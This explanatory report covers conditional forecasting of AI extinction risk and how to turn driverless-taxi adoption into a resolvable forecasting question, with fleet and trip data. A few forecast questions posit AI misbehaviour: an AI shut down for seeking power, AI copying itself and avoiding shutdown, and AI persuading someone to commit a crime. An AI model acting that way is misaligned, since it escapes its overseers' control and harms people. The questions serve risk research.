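D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the forecast doesn't change and grows as the new forecast moves away from the old one. An event that would change the forecast a lot still scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. The researchers divided each score by the score of a perfect question, one whose answer would reveal whether extinction will happen. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that the question should remove. In the invented examples above, the taxis would remove about 3% of the forecaster's uncertainty about strong AI, and the stronger indicator about 30%.

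Few real questions came near 30%. These are some of the average scores:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
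| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AGI by 2070 that also does well on tests of alignment (whether it pursues the goals people intend) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI does a large amount of companies' purchasing by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| A question about RoboCup, the robot football competition | 0.02% | not asked |

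The superforecasters also rated ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. This is good evidence that asking people what would change their minds produces better questions than choosing popular ones does, although the popular questions were not meant to be informative about extinction.

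The order within the table is much less certain. Most of the 3.55% in the second row came from one superforecaster, who gave the event a probability of 0.5% and said it would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%. No two individual questions differed by a statistically significant amount. The purchasing question was chosen at random from those that looked uninformative in the quick round, yet it came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

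The ranking also doesn't apply to forecasts of strong AI. The question of whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040 barely affected the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction, because they thought extinction very unlikely either way. But it would be one of the best questions on the list for forecasting strong AI.

Seven of the superforecasters then considered all sixteen combinations of yes and no for four of their best questions. If all four events happened, their estimate of the risk would be 10.7 times as high, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times as high. Two of the events, mass deaths from AI and cheap extinction-level pathogens, were enough to make it 6.6 times as high. Multiplying the average increases that the superforecasters had given for the four events separately would make the risk more than 1,400 times as high, raising their original estimate of 0.25% to an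 impossible figure above 100%. A few extreme answers inflated those averages, but the events also overlap, so a forecaster who multiplied the increases as if the events were independent would badly overreact.

### What would change the minds of people who disagree?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a related project that brought together 22 people for eight weeks in 2023. The concerned group was 11 people who knew AI well, and the other 11 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Initially, the concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, was 25%, and the sceptics' median was 0.1%. After reading, debate and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

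The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events by 2030 that might explain the gap, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, and the answer would remove 2.43% of the median member's uncertainty. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%, and the answer would remove 1.15%.

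The median member of each group would learn nothing from some popular signposts, including American economic growth averaging 4% a year until 2030 and AI writing academic review articles and top-ten apps by itself. Participants noted that growth had reached 4% in the late 1990s without advanced AI. A measure's usefulness as a signpost can depend on the threshold chosen. A question about growth above 15% in a single year before 2070 scored 8.93% with the concerned group, higher than any of the questions for 2030.

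On another question, about AI robotics, the concerned group's median probability was 20%. Their median risk of catastrophe was 25% if the event happened and 20% if it didn't. If one person held all three views, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.25. Every member of the group would have become more worried if the event happened, but the question removed only 0.46% of the median member's uncertainty and none of the median sceptic's.

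The sceptics' scores had to be low in absolute terms, because a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts one might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't think it more than 10% likely that she will later forecast 1% or more, or that average would exceed 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how far the answer to each question would narrow the disagreement. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would shrink the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, mostly because the concerned person would lower their estimate if there were no such finding. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate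 tenfold, to 1%, but the sceptics thought it very unlikely.

### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

The 0.6 and 0.4 in the example are guesses, because there is no data on how often driverless taxis accompany the arrival of strong AI. A critic could reasonably say that Bayes' rule only makes such guesses look scientific.

The institute's own studies support part of this criticism. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how accurately people forecast one event when assuming another. Their participants often gave contradictory answers until the survey prompted them to revise. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned group to consider two incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median member said this would put the risk of catastrophe at 37%. When the organisers asked for about an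 hour's thought, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. People were also poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their forecasts little, but three lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

However, forecasters who don't state a ratio still assume one. Someone who reads about driverless taxis and decides that strong AI is closer has assumed a ratio above 1, and someone whose forecast barely changes has assumed a ratio near 1. Writing the ratio down beforehand at least prevents a forecaster from choosing it to suit the result, and it lets other people see where they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking the structure of someone else's model and filling in one's own probabilities.

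She doesn't need to know the probabilities exactly. If 0.5 and 0.7 seem equally plausible as the probability of seeing the taxis in a world where strong AI is coming, she can use 0.6. If she can only say that the ratio is between 1.2 and 2, seeing the taxis should raise her forecast from 30% to somewhere between 34% and 46%. That range is vague, but it means she should neither ignore the news nor treat it as decisive. If she can't say whether the ratio is above or below 1, she can't use the taxis as a signpost.

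Some of these guesses will eventually be tested. On Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) page, anyone can forecast the chance of extinction if each of four indicators does or doesn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether they change their forecasts as they said they would. That would show whether people can predict their own updates, but not whether the updates are right.

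## How far have driverless taxis spread, and how are they counted?

By October 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was giving more than half a million paid rides a week with no driver in the car, across 15 American cities. No other American company gave nearly as many. Those rides were still probably less than 1% of American ride-hailing, so forecasters who want to use driverless taxis as a signpost have to decide what to count.

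### Who runs them

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). The half-million figure comes from *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf). Most of the fleet is in a few places. A Bloomberg breakdown from 1 September, reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), lists more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and a few dozen each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo is also testing in London and Tokyo.

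Tesla's driverless taxis are harder to count because the company has run taxis both with and without safety monitors. It started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars and now has more than 1,300, according to the crowd-sourced site Robotaxi Tracker, which Kothari cites in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. That total doesn't separate cars with monitors from those without. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin cars appeared to be running without monitors. In Dallas, Tesla's Model Y taxis have run around the clock since 11 November with no safety operator in the driver's seat, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), though there could still be a monitor in the passenger seat, where Tesla put them in 2025. The clearest case of a driverless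 Tesla taxi is the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. It was carrying the public in Austin and Dallas by early December, and Tesla had announced a launch in Miami for 10 December.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, also builds a vehicle without a steering wheel. It began with free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco that November, where people had to join a waiting list.

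Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese service, provided 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, not far behind Waymo. In November 2025 Pony.ai had 961 driverless taxis and WeRide had roughly 750, and WeRide opened a driverless service in Abu Dhabi the same month. These figures are a year old and all three companies were expanding quickly, so current figures are probably much higher.

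### How fast Waymo's trips have grown

Waymo and Alphabet occasionally announce the weekly total of paid trips, usually when it passes a round number. The February 2026 figure below is from Hong (2026), *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, and the October figure is from Stumpf.

| Date | Paid trips a week, at least |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| October 2024 | 150,000 |
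| February 2025 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 |
| October 2026 | 500,000 |

If trips grow at a steady percentage rate, then:

doubling time = months elapsed × log 2 / log(new figure / old figure)

Trips rose tenfold over the 29 months of the series, which gives an average doubling time of about nine months, but growth slowed over that period. The doubling time was about five months until April 2025 and 14 months from then until February 2026, and it has been about two years since.

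The last of these is uncertain because every figure is a minimum. If the true number in October was 600,000, the doubling time since February would be about 14 months again, and growth would not have slowed further. Such a correction would still leave growth slower than in 2024.

Waymo's growth in California can be checked without waiting for the company to announce figures, because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi services there, publishes operators' trip data every quarter. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was 50% more than a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

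Even that figure depends on the month. Weekly rides in California peaked at 330,400 in April, fell to about 315,000 in June, averaged about 288,000 in July and August, then rose 24% in September. Anyone looking only at the summer would have concluded that the service was shrinking. September 2025 is also a fairer baseline than the summer of 2025, when protests in Los Angeles reduced ridership.

Together, the two sources imply that California accounts for about 70% of Waymo's trips but, on Bloomberg's numbers, only a little over half of its cars. Cars in the newer cities may carry fewer passengers, or the half-million figure may already have been out of date.

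### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Who publishes it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The companies | At each launch |
| Vehicles | Texas Department of Motor Vehicles; Robotaxi Tracker | Continually |
| Paid trips | The companies; CPUC for California | Irregularly; quarterly |
| Driverless miles | The companies; CPUC for California | Irregularly; quarterly |
| Share of ride-hailing trips | Nobody, for the whole country | – |
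| Vehicles per remote assistant | Nobody regularly | – |

Waymo's total number of cities depends on how they are counted. Herger gives it 13 metropolitan areas, but his table has 14 rows, and he says there are really 15 cities because the San Francisco row includes San José. Counting every suburb with its own mayor would give a much higher number.

A launch can also cover only a small part of a city. In September Waymo served about 50 square miles of Houston, about 8% of the city's area, and more than 330 square miles around San Francisco, but each counts as one city. According to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026), Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in late October, an area about as big as Tesla's whole Houston zone. The number of cities did not change because Waymo already operated in all five places.

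Square miles are an imperfect measure of a service's spread because people within the area can't always get a ride. Waymo's latest California filing covers 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. Those are the 18 counties the CPUC had approved in August, and because the public version of the filing omits the number of trips in each tract, Hubbard calls the increase "a statement of intent". Area also doesn't show whether a service closes at night or admits people only from a waiting list, as Zoox's did in San Francisco.

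A new Texas law requires companies to register their driverless vehicles with the state, which gave the public its first precise count there. In June, Waymo had 577 and its smaller competitor Avride had 317, according to *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026). On 17 November, Waymo had 1,321 and Tesla had 1,507, IT之家 reports. Tesla had been 15 behind until 3:45 that afternoon, when the state entered 201 more Tesla cars. A registered car isn't necessarily carrying anyone, so paperwork would have changed the answer to a forecasting question about which company had more driverless cars in Texas.

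Different ways of counting driverless taxis can give very different totals. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders will have missed some, so the number in service was probably between the two.

**Paid trips** are the measure closest to what a taxi service is for, and they are hard to inflate because someone has to want each ride. But this measure would have missed Zoox's free rides, and it counts a five-minute ride the same as an hour's journey to the airport. Passengers in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber, so adding the two companies' totals may count those trips twice.

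Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second quarter, while its rides fell by 3%. Cars with no passenger covered 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests several reasons, including a fleet that had grown faster than demand, cars preparing for new areas, and a network only partly restored after Waymo had kept its cars off freeways. Miles are useful for calculating crash rates, but a company can increase them by sending out empty cars.

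Cumulative totals can also be out of date when they are published. Kothari, writing in December, cites Waymo's August statement that its cars had driven over 200 million miles. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, put the total above 300 million in October. If both figures were current when published, each car would have driven roughly 300 miles a day in between. The average in California was about 170, so "over 200 million" was more likely an old milestone that Waymo was still repeating.

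Tesla's total has a different fault, in that it may include supervised miles. The company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and a million in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not tell whether the new total included supervised driving or tests. If it included neither, Tesla went from about 14,000 miles a day over the summer to about 100,000 a day in the autumn. More than 1,300 cars could drive that far, but the change from "unsupervised" to "autonomous" is a good reason for caution.

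**Share of ride-hailing trips.** Unlike a raw count, a share shows how far driverless cars have replaced drivers, and it is the measure LEAP's forecasters have to predict. The total number of trips is hard to establish. Lyft, the smaller of the two big American ride-hailing companies, gave 828 million rides in the United States and Canada in 2024, or about 16 million a week. If Uber gives three times as many in the same countries, the two provide about 64 million a week, and Waymo's half-million weekly rides are 0.8% of that. The estimate could easily be wrong by a third.

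Waymo's share also depends on the area measured, and must be many times the national figure within the parts of San Francisco and Los Angeles it serves. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo was the cause.

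The number of vehicles per remote assistant ought to be the most revealing measure for someone interested in strong AI, because it bears on how much of the work people still do. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. But the ratio also depends on how long a company will let a stuck car wait, and it leaves out the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

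California's figures on how often cars need help are more informative. Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance there in the third quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides. That is 73 an hour across more than 2,000 cars. If each stop took one person five minutes, a figure assumed for illustration, an average of about six people would be helping at once. The rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles from the second quarter to the third.

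Averages don't show how badly the service can perform on a single day. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at once that the remote assistants fell behind. Cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

### The same service, large and tiny

In early autumn 2026, Waymo operated in six of the nine most populous American cities. The table shows this figure alongside three other ways of describing Waymo's business.

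| Measure | Waymo | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most populous US cities | 6 | 9 | 67% |
| Ride-hailing trips a week | 500,000 | About 64 million | 0.8% |
| Alphabet's revenue, third quarter | At most $372 million | $127.6 billion | At most 0.29% |
| Miles driven in California, third quarter | 33.3 million | About 80 billion | 0.04% |

The revenue figure is for Other Bets, the division of Alphabet that contains Waymo and some smaller businesses. Hong reports that the division lost $2.05 billion in the quarter. Investors had valued Waymo at $126 billion in February, evidently because of what they expected it to become.

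All of these rows are correct. The first shows whether the technology works in many different places, and the last shows whether it has changed how people travel. Readers who see a headline about the first can easily draw conclusions about the last.

### What limits growth

Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to people who spoke to Semafor, the outlet that published DiMauro's report. To meet the first target, it would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo is behind on an earlier plan. In February, when it operated in six metropolitan areas, it said that new investment would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during the year. By October it had reached 15 cities.

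Permits are one constraint on driverless taxis, and they vary a great deal by state, so where the taxis operate depends partly on state law. In August the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) allowed Tesla up to 5,000 driverless cars in the county around Las Vegas for the first year, and Waymo and a company called Aviari up to 1,000 each. The approved area includes the airport, which none of them may serve until the county's aviation department also agrees. Most of Tesla's taxis are in Texas and Florida, which Kothari attributes to lighter rules.

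Vehicle supply is another constraint. In November, 874 of Waymo's 1,321 cars registered in Texas were Jaguars of a model no longer in production. Waymo is replacing them with the Ojai, a van from the Chinese-owned maker Zeekr, and a Hyundai model. Hyundai says it will build "tens of thousands" of these for Waymo. Tesla makes its own cars and plans to end production of its Cybertruck pickup in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for Cybercabs. Yu (2026), in *Waymo's 320 million-km milestone exposes the next robotaxi challenge*, expects chip supply to be the next obstacle.

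However, more cars will not produce more rides if they spend half their miles empty. The California figures suggest that for part of 2026, a lack of passengers, or of permission and ability to go where passengers wanted, limited Waymo more than a lack of cars did.

Waymo still maps an area in detail before it carries passengers there. Weather has caused more visible trouble. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove into flood water in Texas in April and that the company recalled 3,500 vehicles. The recall must have covered nearly every car Waymo had, since they all run much the same software. The coming winter will test the cars in snow in Denver, which opened in September and is the only Waymo city that regularly gets much of it.

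Because the cars share software, one kind of failure can also hold back the service everywhere. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, until the end of July, and the fall in California rides coincided with that pause. The worst case so far is Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. It lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and it never recovered. A forecast that only extends the trend in trips leaves out the chance of another such event.

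## How can driverless taxis be made into a question with a clear answer?

In early 2016, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets, and lost. His readers then argued about which cities should have counted, because a service can be "available" in several senses.

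### Christiano's bets

In April 2016 Christiano put the probability at 60%. If that was right, a bet at even odds had an expected gain of 20 cents per dollar staked (0.6 − 0.4), but he was betting mostly to put his view on record. His estimate was still 50–60% in mid-2017 and had fallen below 50% by 2018. In July 2023 he thought he should have said 30–40% in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

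He thought the first service that might have met the terms was the one in Phoenix in 2022. Readers pointed out that Cruise was also carrying passengers in San Francisco and Austin, and listed five more cities where it had announced or was preparing a service. One asked whether all eight counted. Another answered that San Francisco arguably didn't, because Waymo and Cruise both had waiting lists there, and Cruise served many of its users only from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. in half the city. Waymo also couldn't yet charge for driverless rides there, because the state regulator had postponed its vote.

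Eight is less than ten, so Christiano lost however the bet is read. If he had bet on three cities, the result would have depended on how the waiting lists were treated.

Some of Christiano's bets had a stricter condition, that the service cover more than half of the commutes in each city. He would measure this by multiplying the share of days when the weather lets the cars run by the share of commute endpoints inside the service area. A service that runs on 95% of days and covers half of the endpoints would score 47.5% and fail. This formula is generous, because a commuter needs both ends of the journey inside the area. If the two ends were unrelated, an area with half of the endpoints would contain only a quarter of the commutes. Christiano thought that Phoenix did not yet pass.

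In reply to a reader, he said he would make the same bet again for July 2028. His median estimate was 2.5 years until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities, and 3.5 years under the stricter condition. He had first posted 2 and 2.5 years but changed the figures within a minute, and he told readers to take the change as a sign of how stable his estimates were.

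Christiano's median, two and a half years from then, fell at the end of January 2026. Waymo had added only Austin and Atlanta to its three original areas by the end of 2025, according to *Which new cities will Waymo serve at the end of 2025?*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold. Miami followed, and in February 2026 Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought it to ten metropolitan areas, as New Market Pitch's *Autonomous vehicles* reports. Counting only the 50 largest cities also gives ten, because Orlando is too small to qualify but San José, which Waymo's Bay Area service reaches, is large enough. By either method, the count reached ten in February, within about a month of Christiano's median.

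The stricter forecast runs until the end of January 2027 and is probably too early. In September Waymo covered about 8% of Houston's area, and the consultancy BCG estimates in *Here at Last* that covering a whole service area takes four to six years at current rates. Nobody publishes the share of commutes covered, so the people who made these bets may have to agree on an estimate.

### Other ways to word it

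The 2023 list *AI safety forecasting questions* links to Christiano's bets but changes their terms. Forecasters name the year when driverless taxis will first be "commercially available" in 3, 10 or 100 cities worldwide. The three thresholds are useful because one of them is likely to be informative at any given time. But counting cities worldwide makes the answer harder to check, and "commercially available" doesn't specify whether services with waiting lists count.

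Two well-known programmers, John Carmack and Jeff Atwood, have a bet that looks similar but concerns level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere a person can. Carmack bet that these cars would be available by the start of 2030. Every driverless taxi now in service is at level 4, so Carmack could lose even if a hundred cities had driverless taxis, as long as each service still operated only within a set area.

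The wager comes up in Manifold's *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi*, which had far more detailed rules than Christiano's bets. By 1 January 2025, ten cities of more than 300,000 people needed a service that anyone could register for, in cars with no "test, backup or remote human driver". Shortages of cars were acceptable but restricted experiments were not. In November 2024 the traders' price implied a 73% chance of yes, and they were still arguing about three things:

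- **Waiting lists.** A trader asked whether a service with a waiting list was generally available. Another had treated waiting lists as a kind of shortage, which the rules allowed.
- **Remote help.** One trader thought that remote assistance disqualified every Chinese service, and perhaps Waymo too. Another replied that a person who tells a car which lane is closed isn't driving it.
- **Mixed fleets.** A visitor to Wuhan reported that passengers got a car with or without a driver depending on the route. Driverless cars covered about a quarter of a service area that itself covered about three-quarters of the city, or roughly 19% of Wuhan.

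The question's author called Wuhan "a tough call" and said he cared about whether the technology was widely deployed outside experiments. Several traders sold their shares because they couldn't tell how he would rule. The 73% therefore combined a forecast about taxis with a forecast of how the author would judge them.

It was also unclear which places count as separate cities. The Manifold question about new cities gives a total of five areas at the end of 2025, and its author declined to rule on San José and four smaller towns nearby. Manifold's *How many US metro areas will Waymo serve*, about the same company and date, was resolved as "6–7", presumably because its rules count San José separately from San Francisco. Those rules also accept waiting lists.

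*When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* (isinlor and casens, 2020) makes the answer depend on where the site's forecasters live rather than on a named place. In November 2025, the median forecast was October 2026 for any company's taxis and June 2027 for Tesla's. It is natural for those users to care about this question, but the site could bring the date forward by recruiting forecasters in Phoenix, where driverless taxis already operate.

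### LEAP's share of trips

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, what percentage of American ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles at level 4 automation or above in 2027 and in 2030. Unlike a count of cities, a share of trips needs no rule about waiting lists or city limits, and a service that hardly anyone can use will hardly affect it.

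The last column of the table is a calculation from Waymo's half-million weekly rides in October 2026 to the middle of 2030. It assumes total ride-hailing trips stay at the institute's estimate for 2024.

| Median forecast | 2027 | 2030 | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% | 8 to 9 months |
| Public | 5% | 12% | 10 months |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | 11 months |

Waymo's rides have recently taken 14 months or more to double. If they doubled every 14 months, the share in 2030 would be about 5%. Tesla could make up some of the difference. The experts also disagreed a great deal. A quarter of them gave medians of 10% or less for 2030, and another quarter gave 40% or more.

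All of them saw a starting figure of 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024, which the institute had calculated by dividing Waymo's 36,000 rides a day by an estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day. But Waymo reported 36,000 rides a day in April 2025. In October 2024 it was giving about 21,000 a day, which would have made the starting figure 0.16%.

This affects any forecast extrapolated from the starting figure. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his forecast to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He expected the share to double every year, and his medians of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030 match 0.27% doubled three and six times. Starting from 0.16% would have given him about 1.3% and 10%.

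Mayland first checked what "ride-hailing" covered, whether SAE International might redefine level 4 before 2030, and whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would publish figures as readily as Waymo. He warned that if a question isn't well defined, a hundred people may end up forecasting a hundred different questions.

LEAP's question still doesn't settle which source will decide the answer or how many trips are taken nationally. The institute will use financial reports from the main ride-hailing companies or, if these aren't good enough, ask at least three experts from outside the panel. The experts will probably have to estimate the national total. The institute's figure of 13.6 million trips a day comes to 95 million a week. Using the rougher estimate of 64 million a week, based on Lyft's reported rides, would make every share about 50% larger.

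The date is also unclear. The question covers trips "in the years 2027 and 2030", but the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, describes the same forecasts as being for the end of 2030. If rides were doubling every nine months, the December rate would be about 60% above the mid-year rate.

### Projections by banks and consultancies

Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous Vehicle Market Forecast to Grow Ridesharing Presence* projects about 35,000 driverless taxis in the United States in 2030, with $7 billion in yearly revenue and roughly 8% of the market. The 8% matches the superforecasters' median, but Goldman Sachs seems to mean a share of revenue rather than trips. If each car gave as many rides as Waymo's do now, 35,000 cars would provide about 4.4 million rides a week, or just under 5% of trips based on the institute's total. The projected number of cars may be too low, since Waymo alone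 hopes to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles 2025* (2025) forecasts driverless taxis "in large numbers" in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. Experts surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* expected a large-scale global rollout in 2030, one of several dates that had slipped by a year or two since 2023. Nobody will be able to score either forecast properly, because neither organisation says how many cars make a large number or a large scale. It is unclear, for example, whether a few dozen taxis in San Antonio would count.

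### From "common" to a draft question

To turn "When will driverless taxis be common?" into a question with a clear answer, the person asking has to make a series of choices, and each one leaves out something she might care about.

**Place.** She chooses the 50 most populous American cities rather than the whole world, which would require reliable facts about Wuhan. She ranks them by the Census Bureau's population estimates for 2025. She uses each city's legal limits, so San José and San Francisco are separate cities, as are Phoenix and its neighbour Mesa, whatever the taxi companies call their service areas. She fixes the list now so that no city can enter or leave it later.

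A "when" question asks forecasters to name a year, which is informative but hard to score before the event. A yes-or-no question with a fixed date is simpler. She asks whether ten of the 50 cities will have a service on 31 December 2028. That threshold would be too low if any service counted, because Waymo has already passed it, but she intends to set a stricter requirement for each city than Christiano's main bets did.

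A question's dates also need proofreading. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025) has 31 December 2027 in its title, but according to its text, the site will close the question and determine the outcome after 31 December 2025.

**Who may ride.** Any adult with a phone and a payment card must be able to register and request a ride on the same day. Passengers may have to wait for a car, as they do with Uber, but a service doesn't qualify if people need an invitation or have to join a waiting list to sign up. Passengers must also pay. This excludes free services like the one Zoox launched in Las Vegas, because free rides show little about whether driverless taxis can replace ordinary ones.

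For a taxi to count as driverless, no employee or contractor of the company may be in any seat. Tesla's monitors sat in the passenger seat in 2025, so a rule that only required an empty driver's seat would have counted those cars as driverless. Remote staff may answer a car's requests for guidance but may not steer or brake. An outsider can't easily see the difference, so checking this rule depends on what companies tell regulators. The alternative, a ban on all remote help, would probably disqualify every service in the world. Manifold's *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* ruled out any human backup, and it resolved to no for 2025.

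**Share of the city.** The Manifold question about new cities counted a ride in any part of a city. Christiano's commuting rule is closer to what "common" means, but it requires data that nobody has. She settles for a service area that includes the homes of at least half the city's residents, which anyone can check by comparing the company's map with census data. This rule doesn't account for where people want to go, so a service that leaves out the airport and the main office district could still pass.

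**Suspensions.** A power cut temporarily stopped Waymo's San Francisco service in December 2025. If a question depended on a single day, a similar failure on New Year's Eve could turn a yes into a no. She requires service on at least 75 of the 90 days ending on 31 December 2028. Under this rule alone, Cruise would still have counted at the end of October 2023, a week after it lost its permits, so she also requires that neither the company nor a regulator has ended or indefinitely suspended the service by the deadline. The Manifold question about Tesla had a similar clause and also required 10,000 rides. She would like a minimum number of rides too, but leaves it out because companies rarely publish rides by city.

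The companies' own maps and terms of service will be enough to answer the question in most cases. If regulators' records conflict with these, the regulators' records take priority. If neither source is clear, three people named in advance will vote on the answer.

### Testing the draft on July 2023

A question writer can find gaps in her rules by testing them on a past date. Christiano's deadline is a useful date for this test because the facts are known and people disagreed about them. The test keeps the threshold of ten cities and moves the date to the end of July 2023.

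| Service in July 2023 | Result under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix | Unclear | Open to the public, but perhaps not to half the city |
| Waymo, San Francisco | No | Waiting list; no fares for driverless rides |
| Cruise, San Francisco | No | Waiting list |
| Cruise, Austin and Phoenix | No | Waiting lists |
| Cruise, the five other cities | No | No open public service yet |

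The count is at most one, so the answer is clearly no. If the rules accepted waiting lists and ignored coverage and fares, the count would be at least three. That would change the answer for a threshold of three cities but not for ten. Close cases are much less likely to matter when the threshold is far from the actual count, which is another reason to ask about several thresholds.

The test also exposes a gap. Cruise failed in San Francisco only because of its waiting list. If it had let everyone join, a taxi that many people could use only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. might have counted, since the draft says nothing about hours. The finished question fixes this:

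**On 31 December 2028, will at least ten of the 50 most populous US cities have a driverless taxi service?** The Census Bureau's 2025 estimates and each city's legal limits define the 50 cities. For a city to count, one company's service there must meet every condition. Any adult with a phone and a payment card must be able to register and request a paid ride the same day. No employee or contractor may be in the car, and nobody may steer or brake it remotely in normal service. The service area must contain the homes of at least half the city's residents, and passengers throughout that area must be able to request rides for at least 20 hours a day. The service must have run on at least 75 of the last 90 days, and neither the company nor a regulator may have ended or indefinitely suspended it. The evidence is the company's map and terms on 31 December 2028, but regulators' records take priority.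 If the evidence is unclear, three judges with no financial interest in the companies or the answer, named when the question opens, decide by majority before 31 March 2029. A city on which they cannot reach a majority does not count.

Forecasters can now disagree about taxis without also disagreeing about what the words mean, but the question differs somewhat from whether driverless taxis are "common". For example, a city where driverless taxis give half of all rides but don't run between 1 and 6 a.m. would not count. The best way to guard against odd results like this is to also ask LEAP's question about the share of trips.

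### When no dataset has the answer

The three judges are a small version of the resolution council in *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that relies heavily on the council's judgement. For example, the council would estimate how much money the Chinese government had spent on training AI models, which the authors don't expect the government to disclose. The council would also give a probability that an AI had persuaded someone to commit a crime for the AI's own purposes, so the forecasting site would have to accept answers other than yes and no. AI researchers once volunteered to form a council that any forecasting project could use, with a first round of about a year.

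A council of judges lets people ask about what they care about, such as whether driverless taxis are "common", without having to write nine rules. But forecasters then have to predict the judges' opinions. The organisers can limit this problem by choosing judges who will follow the evidence closely, so that studying the taxis is the easiest way to predict the verdict. They should also bar the judges from betting on the question. A trader advised the creator of the Manifold question about ten world cities to sell his own shares before ruling on it.

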